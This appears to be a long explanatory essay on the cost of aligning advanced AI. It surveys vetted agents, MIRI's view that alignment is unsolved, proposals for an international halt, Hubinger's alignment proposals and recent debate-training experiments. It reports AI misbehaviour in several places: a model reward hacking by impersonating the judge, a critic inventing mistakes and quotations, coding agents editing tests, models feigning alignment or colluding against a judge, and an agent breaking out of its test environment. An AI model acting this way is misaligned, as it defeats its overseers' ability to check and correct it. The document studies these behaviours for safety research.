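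The result depends heavily on the share of actions. At 1%, the same hundredfold cost would double the total, so the added cost is small only near the low end of Gooen's range. Delay adds up differently from compute. If 0.1% of an agent's steps each had to wait for human approval for as long as 1,000 steps take, a task would take twice as long.

Gooen suggests that developers could learn to recognise dangerous tasks, starting with obvious cases such as work on frontier AI models. They could also arrange the work so that only a few steps are dangerous, as companies do when they let a few trusted employees make bank transfers and have everyone else submit requests. He imagines that governments might require vetted agents for certain decisions. He concludes that research on safety methods with a tenfold or hundredfold cost could be very valuable, even though no company would use them for everything.

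One commenter asked what measure would define the top 1% of tasks. Gooen gave examples, such as a database that controls nuclear weapons, but no rule for sorting tasks. He accepts that his proposal would fail if the risk were spread widely across tasks. Misaligned agents make such a spread more likely, because the danger then depends on what the agent does as well as on what people ask it to do. A routine task could become dangerous halfway through if the agent tried to break out of its test environment.

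His own example of frontier AI work is also a problem for a leading developer. Such a company may devote a large share of its compute to building the next model, far more than 0.1%. It would have to find the few research decisions that matter most, such as whether to give a new model access to the company's systems, and apply the expensive safeguards only to those.

Developers also have to choose to spend the money well. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a common assumption that developers will give up only a limited amount of usefulness and will use it on whichever measures add the most safety, but warns that they don't always choose that way. A company might pay for precautions that customers or regulators notice but neglect a cheaper safeguard on its own research. It could spend the full 10% and still leave its most dangerous work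 to ordinary agents.

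## The view that alignment has no price yet because it is unsolved

Gooen's agents cost a hundred times as much as ordinary ones, but his proposal assumes that someone knows how to build them. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI think nobody knows how to build an aligned superhuman AI, so a developer couldn't buy one today even with unlimited money. On this view the word "tax" is misleading, since it suggests that alignment has a price developers are merely reluctant to pay.

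Yudkowsky argued for this view in 2022 in a list of 43 numbered points. He would accept an AI that could carry out a huge engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks developers aren't on course to achieve even that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) quotes a similar claim from Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Yudkowsky, Soares, Scher and Abecassis all work at MIRI.

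Yudkowsky thinks that if a textbook full of simple ideas that work arrived from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares the missing ideas to the switch from the sigmoid to the ReLU in neural networks. The sigmoid, a function used in early networks, carries training signals badly through many layers. The ReLU, which outputs either its input or zero, whichever is larger, takes almost no effort or compute to use, but researchers took decades to find and widely adopt it. Alignment may likewise take little extra effort or compute once someone has found the method, but nobody knows how much work finding it will take.

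### Only one chance with a dangerous system

Developers train a model by letting it act, scoring what it did and adjusting it, but they can't do this with behaviour that would kill them. Yudkowsky concludes that they must train a system while it is too weak to do serious harm, then rely on its good behaviour carrying over to conditions it has never faced, including a real chance to defeat its makers. Developers can simulate that chance in a test, but he expects training against bad behaviour in the test to produce patches that would fail in a much smarter system. He thinks people would learn which ideas work within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries, but that a sufficiently bad mistake would leave no chance to try again.

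Many alignment researchers don't expect harmless systems to turn lethal so suddenly. They think no project will get far ahead of the others and that misaligned AI will cause smaller disasters first, so developers can catch the failures early and share the fixes. The attack on Hugging Face fits this view fairly well, since OpenAI could still pause some of its training and respond.

Developers can also deliberately cause a dangerous behaviour in a weak model and practise removing it. Yudkowsky agrees that this helps if researchers foresee later problems, reproduce them early, and find fixes that still work on the real ones. Foresight mattered in Canale's pilot, where safety training mostly failed to remove the planted backdoor unless the trainers knew its trigger. Early practice could therefore make many problems easy to fix, but it helps much less with a problem that nobody has thought of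 or that a system has reason to hide.

### Methods that may stop working

Yudkowsky offers a rough way to guess how many problems will stay hidden until late. He expects a superintelligence to pretend to be aligned to fool its developers. Someone who knew nothing else about the full set of problems might guess that this problem appears about halfway through the sequence, so about half the problems would show up only after AI had started deceiving people. The guess is weak, but it explains why he doesn't expect an untroubled period of testing to reveal most of what can go wrong.

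He also expects a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good aims do. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong aim as long as the system behaves well on the training tasks. Like others at MIRI, he compares this with human evolution. People's drives led them to leave descendants fairly reliably until a quick burst of technological progress that included contraception. He expects many safeguards to fail at about the same time when AI abilities increase sharply.

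Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, disputes this in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He points out that improvements in capability have usually worked well with existing alignment methods, and he expects this to continue. For example, developers applied RLHF to GPT-3 and kept using it on much stronger models. Others add that researchers can try most deep-learning techniques on small models first and see how the results change with size, so they should have some warning when a method starts to fail. They also note that language models seem more like people than like the single-minded optimisers that earlier theorists expected.

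This record would be very reassuring if superhuman models needed the same kinds of method as today's models, but nearly all of RLHF's successes come from tasks where people could judge the answers. A test on a small model can't show what happens when nobody understands the output, unless researchers find a way to imitate that situation. Scher and colleagues also judge the record so far less favorably. People can still trick leading models into giving answers that developers try to block, and reasoning models exploit loopholes and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. Scher and colleagues consider these problems far easier than aligning superintelligence.

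The two sides also disagree about how long AI will stay near the human level. In *The Problem*, a summary of its case, MIRI argues that AI is unlikely to stay long at the level of the best human scientists, because designers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, while evolution had no comparably easy way to enlarge the human brain. Critics think AIs of roughly human ability may exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, which would give people time to study them and use them for research. MIRI also expects AI to be better than people at some skills while still being worse at others. If so, it will be hard to tell when those years have begun, and many of them could pass before a developer noticed.

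### Research time that money can't buy

Yudkowsky doubts that hiring more people would speed up alignment research, because the field can't reliably distinguish real progress from work that only looks like progress. He thinks spending a billion dollars on it would produce mostly noise. He also doesn't expect much from paying famous scientists $5 million each, since many of them earned their reputations in fields where people can quickly tell which results are good. He had slightly more hope for large rewards paid after someone had produced good work.

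Some research also has to happen in order. Suppose a method needs five ideas, each of which depends on the one before and takes a year to find. Ten times as many people won't finish the work in six months unless they can shorten each step. In a 2021 discussion with other researchers, Yudkowsky estimated that once one group could build AGI, the next group would need three months to two years. A five-year sequence would not fit in that gap.

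AI might shorten the steps. If AI systems could do each one ten times as fast, the five years would become six months. Christiano's hopes for the hand-over depend on something like this, as did OpenAI's 2023 plan for an automated alignment researcher. But *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that an "AI scientist" won't solve the safety problem. Other critics object that the plan uses untried methods on a problem of unknown difficulty, and that the more of the work people hand over, the harder it will be for them to tell whether it is succeeding.

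How much AI can help therefore depends on which results people can check. People can test whether a new technique stops a known form of cheating, so AI could speed up that research a great deal, but theories about how a much smarter mind will behave are hard to test. If Yudkowsky is right that funders can't recognise progress on such theories, speeding up the research would mostly produce more papers that funders can't judge reliably.

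### What a 100% tax means

One common scale for the alignment tax runs from 0%, meaning no tax, to 100%, meaning people know how to build unsafe AGI but not safe AGI. Some researchers put infinity at the top instead of 100%, but they mean the same thing.

This percentage is different from Leike's, in which a 100% tax means twice as much compute. The two are easy to connect for costs. If alignment adds T times the cost of the unaligned system, its share of the careful developer's total bill is

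s = T / (1 + T).

Alignment's share of the total cost is 50% if it doubles the cost of a system (T = 1), and 99% if it makes the system cost a hundred times as much (T = 99). The share reaches 100% only if T is infinite, so a very expensive method and no method at all can give almost the same figure. They call for different responses, because a developer with enough money can pay for the expensive method.

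Vivek Hebbar, an AI safety researcher, puts the boundary lower in notes for a debate about the alignment tax. If alignment needs between 1% more compute and a hundred times as much, and several rivals remain close, he calls it a tax. If it needs between a hundred and 10^25 times as much, he classes it as "alignment isn't solved", along with the case where nobody has a method that needs less than an astronomical amount of compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations. A hundred times as much would be 4 × 10^26, a very large project, and ten billion times as much would be 4 × 10^34, which no company or government could pay for.

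Hebbar's scheme also explains why researchers disagree about whether the tax matters. Some expect a breakthrough to take alignment from impossible to trivially cheap, with a cost below 0.001%, so they focus on finding the method and think little about competition. Some think a workable method already exists at a moderate cost, so they worry mainly about incentives. Others expect people to find a method and then struggle to get everyone to pay for it.

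In one of his cases, a large tax does no harm. The leading group is far enough ahead to bear it, then uses its AI for a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to end the period of danger. Yudkowsky thought in 2022 that preventing others from building a dangerous AGI would require such an act.

### Impossible, unsolved, or solved up to a point

Someone who puts the tax at 100% could mean that no alignment method can exist. *The Control Problem* includes an argument for this. An AGI would affect a world with far more interactions than its hardware could measure or model, so it would have to keep detecting and correcting its errors, and those corrections couldn't cover everything. If the argument is sound, further research can't reduce the tax. But the argument may also rule out systems that already work. Engineers run power grids without modelling every effect, because they only need to prevent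 the dangerous ones. The argument would have to show that an AGI's dangerous effects can't be limited in the same way.

Calling alignment unsolved is a weaker claim than calling it unsolvable. Yudkowsky thinks a method exists but that people are unlikely to find it in time, so one discovery could reduce the tax from 100% to almost nothing.

Alignment could also work up to some level of ability and fail beyond it. The tax would then be small for today's models and 100% for the first models above that level. A developer who reached it would have to stop or continue without alignment. Christiano's approach can still work in this case if the best aligned system is good enough to help people align stronger ones. Yudkowsky objects that a system kept weak enough to be safe won't stop someone else from building a stronger one and destroying the world six months later.

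### An average with no finite value

It is hard to say how large the tax is "on average" if there may be no method. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that alignment adds one month, a 40% chance that it adds two years, and a 20% chance that no method exists. These odds are invented. In months, the average is

0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 24 + 0.2 × ∞,

which has no finite value. Replacing infinity with a large number doesn't help, because the chosen number then decides the answer. Twenty years gives an average of 58 months, and a hundred years gives 250. Leaving out the last case gives 12.5 months, but that assumes a method exists. The median is two years, which is finite, but it would still be two years if the chance of no method were 1% or 49% and the two-year case made up the difference.

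The 0 to 100% scale gives an average, but not a useful one. If a corner-cutting project takes 24 months, alignment takes up 4% of the careful project's time in the first case, 50% in the second and 100% in the third. The average is about 42%, which corresponds to a 17-month delay. A developer who set aside 17 months for alignment would have a 60% chance of failing.

It is more useful to ask how likely the cost is to fit within a given budget:

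| Extra time available | Chance that alignment fits |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 1 month | 0% |
| 1 month to just under 2 years | 40% |
| 2 years or more | 80% |

With these odds, a company with a nine-month lead has no better chance than a company with a two-month lead. Coordination that extended the nine months to two years would double the chance of success, but any time beyond that would add nothing. The answer also depends on how much risk people accept, and *Safety tax functions* uses a separate cost curve for each level of risk.

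The table would change if some of the 20% stood for methods that nobody has found yet. Suppose half of it covered cases where a method takes thirty years to find, and the other half covered cases where no method can exist. A thirty-year pause would then raise the chance from 80% to 90%. Someone who thinks alignment is merely unsolved therefore has a reason to want a very long pause, while someone who thinks it is impossible would want a permanent ban.

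### Stopping instead of paying

In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said the main obstacle was technical and coordination among a handful of projects wouldn't save anyone. He thought the world would never shut down progress in computing. A year later he wrote that even an agreement among all the powerful developers would only postpone the disaster unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. Scher and colleagues now propose something close to such a worldwide halt.

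Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban any training run above 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. Because better algorithms can make a model more capable without more computing power, the coalition would also ban some AI research, as countries already do with research on nuclear and chemical weapons.

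At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to AI chips. Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI systems. Scher and colleagues think the halt must cover every country. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up.

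The proposal doesn't require certainty that alignment will fail. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since governments impose strict rules on industries such as nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely. They admit that the agreement would give up useful AI, burden industry, end the American lead, and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think the current course would create more. They also say that the political will doesn't yet exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

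The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more worried about concentrated power. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he warns that many kinds of international restraint would centralise AI development, especially if they let safety research continue and allow a later restart. He also worries that restraint could unwisely give ground to authoritarian states. A ban on research might also prohibit some of the work that the halt is meant to make time for. Inspectors could reasonably have classed RLHF, for example, as either safety or capabilities research. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, but narrower restrictions would also allow more capabilities progress.

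### Whether a partial solution would be enough

The demand for a very long halt is harder to defend if people need less than a full solution. Carlsmith's definition of a solution, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, doesn't require that people can safely build ever more capable systems, keep pace with extremely incautious rivals, or permanently prevent AI from escaping human control. He also points out that people could get benefits of superintelligence safely without building superintelligent agents, and could give up some benefits for safety.

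Carlsmith's partial solution could put a finite price on a worthwhile goal, even if nobody can price the full solution. A developer might, for example, use a weaker system to find new medicines and accept that it won't run a company. But Carlsmith drops the requirement to keep up with incautious rivals, who could still build the dangerous system. His partial solution is therefore enough only if someone restrains those rivals or if the safe systems are strong enough to protect people from what the rivals build.

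Yudkowsky thinks no AI can be both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop every rival. His critics reply that protection needn't come from one decisive act. Several aligned projects could stay ahead of the careless ones, catch their failures early and spread better methods. The aligned projects would still need a method that works on systems strong enough to give that protection, but perhaps for only a few generations of AI at a time. A partial solution could be enough if those generations arrive years apart, but if they arrive within months, the developers would face Yudkowsky's problem again with little time to solve it.

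## How competitive the concrete proposals for aligning advanced AI are

Most predictions of the alignment tax don't specify which method developers will use to align advanced AI. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, compared specific methods in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He asked whether each one would be safe and whether it would be competitive enough for developers to use. He pointed out that a proposal to do nothing would be safe by itself but wouldn't change what happens by default.

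### What "competitive" means

Hubinger split competitiveness into two parts. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without completely losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system could do the work people want advanced AI to do.

A method can be training-competitive and still produce a system that doesn't do what customers want. Suppose a developer leads its rivals by nine months and a method adds two months to training. The method is training-competitive because the developer keeps seven months of its lead. But if the finished system can only answer chemistry questions and customers want an AI to run their accounts, that lead is worth little.

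Some readers objected that the two tests amount to one, because a developer can usually improve performance by training more. But some methods stop improving or get worse with more training.

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) divides competitiveness into performance, cost and date. Cost covers both building and running a system, so one that needs an expensive monitor whenever it runs can do badly on cost even if it was cheap to train. Date is how early developers can finish building the system.

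Which of these matters most depends on how AI develops. Kokotajlo imagines a case in which the first project to reach a certain level improves so quickly that it gains lasting control, so a rival system twice as capable and half the price would lose if it took 100 days longer to build. If AI instead takes over the economy gradually over several decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, and the cheapest and most capable designs win. In a long struggle between a few powerful factions, he expects the quality of their AI advisers to matter much more than the price.

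### Reinforcement learning with inspection

One of Hubinger's proposals is to train an agent by reinforcement learning in an environment that rewards honesty, cooperation and following instructions. This is meant to copy the pressures that made humans fairly cooperative. People then examine the trained model with transparency tools, which partly reveal its internal computation, and look for inputs that make it behave dangerously. If they find a problem, they can discard the model and start again. Hubinger thought these checks were unlikely to catch a model that was actively trying to fool the tools.

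He gave no firm score on either test. Reinforcement learning could be expensive because the agent has to generate its own experience and learns slowly from it. An environment that rewards good behaviour might be even harder to simulate. But if no other method produces powerful AI, careless developers will have to pay for reinforcement learning too, so the tax is only the extra cost of the better environment and the inspections. Performance depends on whether developers can reward every skill they want, from good decisions to fine motor control.

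### Amplification

Hubinger's version of Christiano's iterated amplification repeats a simple loop:

1. A person answers questions with help from the current model, usually by breaking each question into smaller ones for the model to answer.
2. Developers train the model to imitate the answers that the person gave with its help.
3. The person uses the improved model to answer harder questions, and the training starts again.

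Suppose the person always splits a question into five parts, and the first model is useless. After one round, the model imitates one person working alone. After two rounds, it imitates a person with five such helpers, or six people in all, and after five rounds, 781 people. With unlimited training, it would imitate an endless tree of people consulting each other.

Consulting 781 people for every answer would be impractical, so the model has to find a shorter way to the answer the tree would give. Hubinger considers this compression necessary for training competitiveness. He expected imitation to be competitive for thinking tasks such as general decision-making, but not for controlling a robot's hand and similar tasks.

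Performance depends on whether hard tasks can be broken into easier ones. Checking a company's accounts is easy to split up because different people can check different pages. A proof that depends on one unexpected idea may not split up at all, because nobody knows which smaller questions to ask until they have the idea. If the most valuable work is like the proof, even a perfectly trained model would fall short. Hubinger noted that the decomposition only has to work for people trained to do it.

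He combined amplification with regular oversight. Whenever developers update the model being imitated, a person uses an earlier model to help check the new one for deception. Training would stall if no model ever passed. Developers could instead train the model directly to pass the check, but this needs more oversight and might teach the model to look safe without being safe.

Another variant rewards the model for answers that a person approves of, instead of training it to imitate the person. People are often better at recognising good ideas than at having them, so this could make the model more capable. But like RLHF, it could reward ideas that only sound good, and if those ideas took years to fail, a developer would underestimate the tax.

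Kokotajlo guessed that amplification would be fairly competitive on date but less so on cost and performance. Its supporters aimed for an overhead of about 10% but conceded that the best version at the time was neither competitive nor able to stay aligned at scale.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Developers train a model to argue against a copy of itself in front of a human judge. The judge may not be able to answer the question alone, but may be able to tell which side has the better argument. In Hubinger's version, the debaters can also question earlier versions of each other and use transparency tools to show the judge signs of deception.

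Debate scores best on theoretical performance among the methods described here. Researchers have proved that arbitrarily strong debaters who can cross-examine each other could convince a time-limited judge of the answer to any problem in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions would take exponentially long to check directly. Hubinger warned that this might mean little in practice, since no real model is arbitrarily strong.

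The training score is worse because people judge debates slowly. Similar self-play training worked very well for games such as Go, but a computer can score a game of Go instantly. Suppose training takes ten million debates and a person needs ten minutes to judge each one, for a total of about 1.7 million hours. At $50 an hour, the judging would cost about $83 million, which a leading company could pay. But a thousand full-time judges would need ten months, which could use up the company's whole lead. Debate with human judges might therefore pass Kokotajlo's cost test but fail his date test.

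Hubinger suggested training a model to predict what human judges would decide and using its verdicts instead of theirs. He warned that this could create new problems.

### Microscope AI and STEM AI

Microscope AI is one of two proposals that avoid building a general agent. Developers train a model only to predict data, and use transparency tools to check that it isn't pursuing goals of its own. People then study what the model has learned and make the decisions themselves. For example, a biologist might learn about a disease by examining a model that predicts its course.

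Hubinger expected the predictor to be affordable, since language models like GPT-2 were already successful, but he didn't know how much it would cost to extract the knowledge. Performance was the biggest uncertainty. The method could help a chief executive make a few important decisions, but it couldn't handle millions of small ones that are not worth hiring a person to make.

STEM AI learns only science, engineering and mathematics. It would know little about people and so be worse at deceiving them. Its training cost depends on how hard those subjects are to learn without the rest of human knowledge. Hubinger thought it could be extremely valuable, for example by helping to cure major diseases, but it couldn't help with alignment research, which requires thinking about people. It might make the world more dangerous by speeding up the technology for building AI without making AI easier to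 align.

### Training a model with debate

Debate now has the most informative test of these proposals. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judging the answers. Except in one comparison run, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

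Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The model started inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written verdicts shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, Alice solved the problem and Bob criticised her solution. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice was right. Alice's reward was her share of the votes, and Bob's was the rest. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The same model reached 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers, so debate closed

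(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap.

Whether this counts as a tax depends on the task. A developer with the correct answers would train on them and avoid debate's 2.6-point loss. But on tasks without known answers, even a careless developer has to rely on a judge, and in this experiment debate beat the judge alone. That developer also could not tell when accuracy had peaked, and training past the peak would make the model worse. So on such tasks debate could improve performance while still making training more expensive.

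The researchers report the training cost as a list rather than a total:

- Debate needed more training steps to reach its peak.
- They cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of the baseline's to keep training stable.
- Only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, because the other half trained it to criticise solutions.
- One network played both roles, which may have interfered with each other. Separate networks would have doubled the memory needed.
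- The software was more complicated.

Debate training adds little or no running cost. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the same research, that the deployed model gives only Alice's first answer, so customers don't pay for Bob.

How much debate adds to total training compute depends on the share that goes to reinforcement learning. Suppose, as an invented example, that debate quadruples the compute for that stage. If reinforcement learning originally takes 2% of the compute, the total rises by 6%, and if it takes 40%, the total rises by 120%. Debate could therefore add little compute for a chatbot like InstructGPT and a great deal for an agent that learned most of its skills through reinforcement learning.

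### Why the result may not extend to superhuman AI

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. A single critique then protected the judge less well, but when Alice could reply to Bob, accuracy nearly matched the stronger judge's accuracy with one critique. Developers may be able to make up for a weaker judge by paying for longer debates. But the experiment compared only two judges, so it can't show whether the necessary length grows slowly or explosively as AI moves beyond human ability.

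The critic, Bob, also learned to cheat. It wrote in bold and capitals, and with the weakened judge it invented quotations. In early runs without a word limit, it fooled the judge so often that accuracy collapsed. Limiting its critiques to 50 to 150 words fixed the problem but could also stop it from explaining a subtle mistake. Another team, using smaller models, found that accuracy rose even as the critic learned to call correct answers wrong and the judge increasingly agreed.

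Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may be dishonest as long as Alice learns to give correct answers. They compare him to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, but they worry that his tricks will crowd out real criticism. They also say debate works only if both models are trying to win. Models that already share a hidden aim could cooperate to fool the judge, so developers would have to start debate training before such aims appear.

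Researchers have designed other forms of debate to handle arguments that sound persuasive but are too complicated for a judge to check. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tested one of these, prover–estimator debate, by training language models on long reasoning tasks. They report that the incentives didn't match the intended behaviour, even though they had carefully based the rewards on the theory.

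### Adding a critic without training it

A cheaper option is to leave the models as they are and have a second one criticise each answer. Earlier research found that AI-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes invent problems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how much a critic helps a weaker AI judge tell right answers from wrong ones, compared with having the stronger model defend its own answer without a critic. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

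| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0, or +7.3 with simpler instructions |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Abstract grid puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Abstract grid puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant |

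In the three successful pairs, the critic mostly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. This helps in training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake. Nearly all of the benefit came from one critique rather than the replies that followed. Extra compute alone doesn't explain the improvement, because on the programming tasks, giving the judge a second defender instead of a critic didn't close the gap.

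If a critique takes as much compute as the original answer and the verdict takes little, checking every answer roughly doubles the compute used, a tax of about 100% in Leike's unit. A developer who uses critiques only to score training examples would avoid this extra compute once customers start using the model.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising mistakes and the judge checked the critic's claims. A superhuman critic would easily meet the first condition, but the second is less certain. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of the reviewed correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. A person facing a superhuman critic could also start repeating its claims instead of checking them, especially if checking took days. Elasky and colleagues also cite Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025),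 who compared debate with three other kinds of oversight. Debate did best at a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, but every kind succeeded less often as the gap grew.

### Human judges and AI judges

Debate became cheaper partly because AI judges replaced human ones. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design the rules, audit the results and improve the process instead of judging individual answers. They think human judgement is hopelessly impractical for agents that can use millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on one task.

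But people may use debate better than the AI judges that replace them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% in experiments about ten scientific and technological discoveries, but weaker AI judges didn't correct themselves in the same way. People also seemed to do better on related subtopics afterwards, going from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference wasn't close to statistically significant.

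The results are hard to reconcile with those of Elasky and colleagues, whose AI judges often improved. The tasks may explain the difference. A judge can test a computer program or a grid puzzle step by step, but judging a claim about a scientific discovery takes knowledge that a weaker model may lack. If so, AI judges could replace people in debates about work that is easy to check, but people would still have to judge the rest, and ten months of human judging would again be a realistic estimate of the time needed. Even the human judges were wrong about two times in five after the debate.

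Progress has still been considerable. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) notes that earlier attempts to train debating models hadn't significantly improved judges' accuracy. Two years later, Google DeepMind researchers kept a weaker judge reliable for most of a full training run, though only in mathematics.

### How agents change the 2020 scores

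In 2020, Hubinger was unsure whether developers would need reinforcement learning to build powerful AI, but they now use it heavily. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, many of the most impressive abilities of current AI come from training on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the result. Starting from pretrained models spared developers some of the cost that Hubinger feared.

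This makes reinforcement learning look more training-competitive than he expected, but his aligned version would still take extra resources. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent that changes the tests instead of fixing the program. If it is rewarded for this often enough, it may learn that the ends justify the means in other situations too. A careful developer has to spend resources on rewards that catch such behaviour, and separately on the inspection tools. Debate now looks more like one way to get better rewards for reinforcement learning than a rival to it.

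Amplification based only on imitation looks less competitive than it did. Imitating people with AI helpers might still produce excellent answers, but it has to compete with agents that can discover strategies no person would have shown them. Hubinger's list already included a compromise in which the model learns partly by imitation and partly from rewards in an environment. Relying more on imitation would make the model easier to understand but might make it less capable, and that lost capability would be the tax.

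Developers who use AI judges keep part of the original loop. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current models to provide the rewards that train the next generation, which resembles the approval-based variant of amplification. The main difference is that a person no longer takes part in each judgement. This saves a great deal of money and time, but an uncorrected mistake in one generation's judgement could affect the next.

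Microscope AI still starts from a predictor that developers would train anyway, but its performance score has fallen because agents now do many of the small tasks that Hubinger thought microscope AI couldn't handle. STEM AI has a similar problem. Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues tested general language models on mathematics, code and puzzles. A developer that removed human language and behaviour from the training data would probably lose much of what made those models good at technical work. Both designs could still be useful for particular jobs, but neither looks like a replacement for general agents.

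There still isn't enough evidence to rank the methods for such agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of ways to make autonomous systems safer, describes the evidence for debate as mostly theoretical. It finds better support for scoring each step of a model's reasoning in mathematics, where people or programs can check many steps. Open-ended work often has no such checks.

### What result would settle the question

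A decisive experiment would test agents on open-ended work such as research, where nobody can quickly score the answers. One team would train an agent using debate with a weaker judge. Another would spend the same total compute, counting judges, critics and additional training steps, on the best method a careless developer would use. Experts with plenty of time could then grade both agents' work. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest a cheaper substitute for the experts, a more powerful AI judge that isn't used in training.

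Researchers would then have to repeat the comparison with larger and larger gaps in ability between the judge and the agent. If debate continued to match the careless method with about 10% more compute as the gap grew, that would strongly support Christiano's hope of nearly competitive aligned AI. If the debates had to keep getting longer, the tax would grow as agents became more capable. If accuracy collapsed at some gap however long the debates were, no amount of extra compute would make debate competitive beyond that point.

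The experiment would also need agents with hidden aims, because a model can give good answers without having good motives. Kenton and colleagues tried only a mild version of this, by telling the models to mislead the judge. Reinforcement learning soon taught Alice to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. But with the weakened judge, Bob kept inventing mistakes until the end of training, and the judge kept believing him.

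## Whether the cost is paid once or again for every model

Some of the extra costs of training with debate occur only once. A developer can reuse the more complicated software for later models, but every new model needs the extra training steps. A fixed cost is one that a developer pays once for a method, like the software or the research behind it. A per-model overhead is one that the developer pays again for every model. If F is the fixed cost and hᵢ is the overhead on model i, aligning n models costs

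F + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ.

Suppose every model has the same budget, and finding an alignment method costs half of one budget, paid once. Over five generations of models, the research adds an average of 10% to the cost of each. A 10% overhead on every model costs the same over those five generations, but it continues with each later model. After ten generations, the research averages 5% per model, while the overhead is still 10%. The difference is larger if budgets grow. If each model costs three times as much as the last, the first five together cost 121 times as much as the first, and research worth half the first model's budget adds only 0.4% to their total.

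The developer pays for the research before building the first aligned model, so that model costs 50% more than a corner-cutting rival's, and the rival may win the market before later models bring the average down. The example also assumes that the method keeps working for five generations. If it fails after two, the research adds 25% to the cost of each model, and if every model needs a new method, it adds 50%. Much of the disagreement about fixed costs is therefore about how long a method will last.

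A loss of performance can also compound. Suppose each generation of AI builds the next, and alignment adds 10% to the compute each one needs to match an unaligned model, on top of any shortfall it inherits. After five generations, a developer who aligns every model needs 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61 times as much compute as a rival who aligns none, a tax of 61%. After ten, the tax is 159%. If people do the research and build each model from scratch, models inherit no shortfall and the tax stays at 10%. Compounding therefore becomes a bigger worry as AI does more of the AI research.

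### What InstructGPT's cost depended on

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. He wrote that most of this cost didn't depend on the model's size, and that improving the alignment of a language model ten times smaller or larger would have taken about as much effort. If development cost rises in proportion to size, the same work would cost 0.5–2% as much as developing a model ten times larger.

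He also noted that developers don't behave this way. A more expensive model justifies more effort on alignment, including a larger team, so spending on alignment tends to rise with the budget. A company that always spends 10% on alignment is spending what it thinks is worthwhile, and may need much less or much more.

A cost that doesn't depend on a model's size can still recur with each new model. The drop from nine months to three in OpenAI's alignment pipeline suggests that about two-thirds of the original time was a one-time cost and the other third recurs. However, the AI-assisted evaluation that Leike wanted for harder tasks would add a new one-time cost.

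### AI systems that do the alignment research

Leike expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research, and these systems will have a performance tax of their own. He works out how much that would matter if every new generation of AI needed a certain amount of alignment work. Suppose an untaxed AI could do the work with compute worth 1% of the new model's development cost. An aligned AI with a 1,000% tax needs ten times as much on top of that, so the total is

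1% × (1 + 10) = 11%

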